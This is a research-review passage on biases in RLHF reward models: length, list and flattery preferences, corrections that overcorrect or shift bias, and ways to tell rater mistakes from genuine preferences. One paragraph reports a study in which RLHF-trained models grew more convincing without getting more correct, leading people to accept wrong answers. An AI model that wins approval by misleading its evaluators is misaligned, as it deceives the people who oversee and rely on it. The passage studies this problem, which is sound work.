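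They also needed pairs that differ only in unwanted ways. Paraphrasing an answer can accidentally change its content, so they instead attached two existing answers to an unrelated question and labelled them a tie. A long and a short answer about passports are equally useless to someone asking about soup, so neither should score higher because of its length. The training loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal.

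With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, average accuracy on RewardBench was 87.8 per cent, up from 82.5 per cent with an earlier augmentation method. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 74.7 to 87.1 per cent. But with Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the difficult chat questions fell from 64.8 to 61.7 per cent. The method assumes that the true score depends only on the question and the wanted attributes, so it assumes separability at that level of description. It also relies on a language model to determine what people want. Training on the ties teaches the reward model to give length no value when the content is irrelevant, but it can't establish how much detail a relevant answer needs.

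Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added an unwanted feature to answers that raters had already rejected, and trained reward models to keep rejecting them. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent on average, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. However, it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for list structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. The original models already favoured lists about as much as people did, and flattery less than people did, so training against these features moved the models further from human judgements.

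Correcting one feature can also shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with increasing penalties for length. At the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, both stayed at their original levels. The researchers attribute these changes to the length penalty discouraging hedging, which reward models already score lower. Shorter answers may also leave less room for reasoning, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

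A published length correction, retested on five reward models, reduced the average correlation between score and length across all general requests from 0.32 to 0.04. After the correction, the four newest models favoured shorter answers when comparing answers to the same request, but all five favoured longer answers on maths problems. A correction based on an overall average can therefore hide opposite errors on different questions, as we'd expect if some questions need more words than others.

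Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably detect such failures, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They construct four cases that look identical on the fixed set and differ only in the language model that training starts from. After training, the correction succeeds in one case and overcorrects in another. In the other two, it shifts the model towards a different unwanted feature, and the answers improve overall in only one of them. Telling the cases apart requires examining the answers the model gives after training, including features of those answers that the correction wasn't meant to change. They surveyed 30 published methods and found that none had been reported with all the necessary evidence.

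### Correct the labels, correct the model or accept the raters' choices

If f_r differs from f_h, one response is to correct the labels. Movva and colleagues did this for LMArena votes that favoured harmful answers over refusals. A reward model trained on the new labels scored 37 per cent higher on safety, with no loss in overall performance. This was a fairly easy case because the developers already knew which answers they wanted.

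Asking the same raters more detailed questions may not be enough. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring accuracy and other qualities separately improved the judgements of language models but made no significant difference to those of crowdworkers. The reason may be that raters' overall impression of an answer affects their separate ratings. When Hosking and colleagues showed people an answer to a different question, the raters correctly marked it as irrelevant but also as less factual, though the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the question.

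The developer can leave the labels alone and correct the model, either by removing the feature afterwards or by adding training pairs that oppose it. This is cheaper than collecting new judgements, but the developer has to know how much of the feature is unwanted. Assuming that all of it is unwanted can make results worse, as happened with lists and flattery.

Others would accept much of what raters choose. A chapter on RLHF published by Manning argues that people value style and that style is intertwined with information. On this view, making a chatbot more fun to talk to is a real improvement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that raters weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone differently, and calls for datasets to include each person's labels, not just an average. Developers could then fit different functions for different people.

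A developer needn't treat every feature the same way. Accepting the raters' labelling function seems right when they simply prefer lists or paragraphs, but not when they prefer confident answers because they missed the errors in them.

### Telling a mistake from a preference

The clearest evidence that a feature misleads raters is that it changes a belief someone can check, such as whether an answer contains errors. A rater who simply likes lists needn't be mistaken about anything. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. A preference for confident writing can't explain this disagreement.

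Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether answers were correct, then compared their judgements with known solutions. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on reading questions and 18.3 per cent on programming problems. The comparison shows that the raters made mistakes, but not which features of the answers misled them.

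When there is no answer key, researchers could show raters the same pair again with more time and with the errors or repetition marked. A rater who switches was probably mistaken the first time, and one who makes the same choice may actually prefer that answer. Some raters might switch only because they take the marks as a hint, so the experiment would also need pairs with harmless passages marked.

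Raters' own reasons offer weaker evidence. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes a method in which people report which features matter to them as well as which example they prefer. In one dataset, Movva and colleagues found that 60.4 per cent of raters' written explanations matched at least one feature detected in the pair being explained, compared with 33.3 per cent for randomly chosen features. If someone says that length doesn't matter but consistently chooses padded answers, that suggests a mistake, though people often describe their own reasoning poorly.

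Researchers should also check that raters are responding to the feature itself. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, jargon was less popular when it was the main difference between two answers than it had been in the training data, so its apparent appeal in that data may have come from something that accompanied it. List structure was more popular when isolated in the same way, which suggests that people do like it.

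Agreement with the user is harder to classify. Someone who chooses a flattering answer because they think it is accurate has made a mistake that a fact-check can reveal, but someone who prefers the answer despite knowing it is inaccurate has made no such mistake. A developer who still trains the model to correct that person is choosing accuracy over the person's preference, and measuring the preference further cannot justify that choice.
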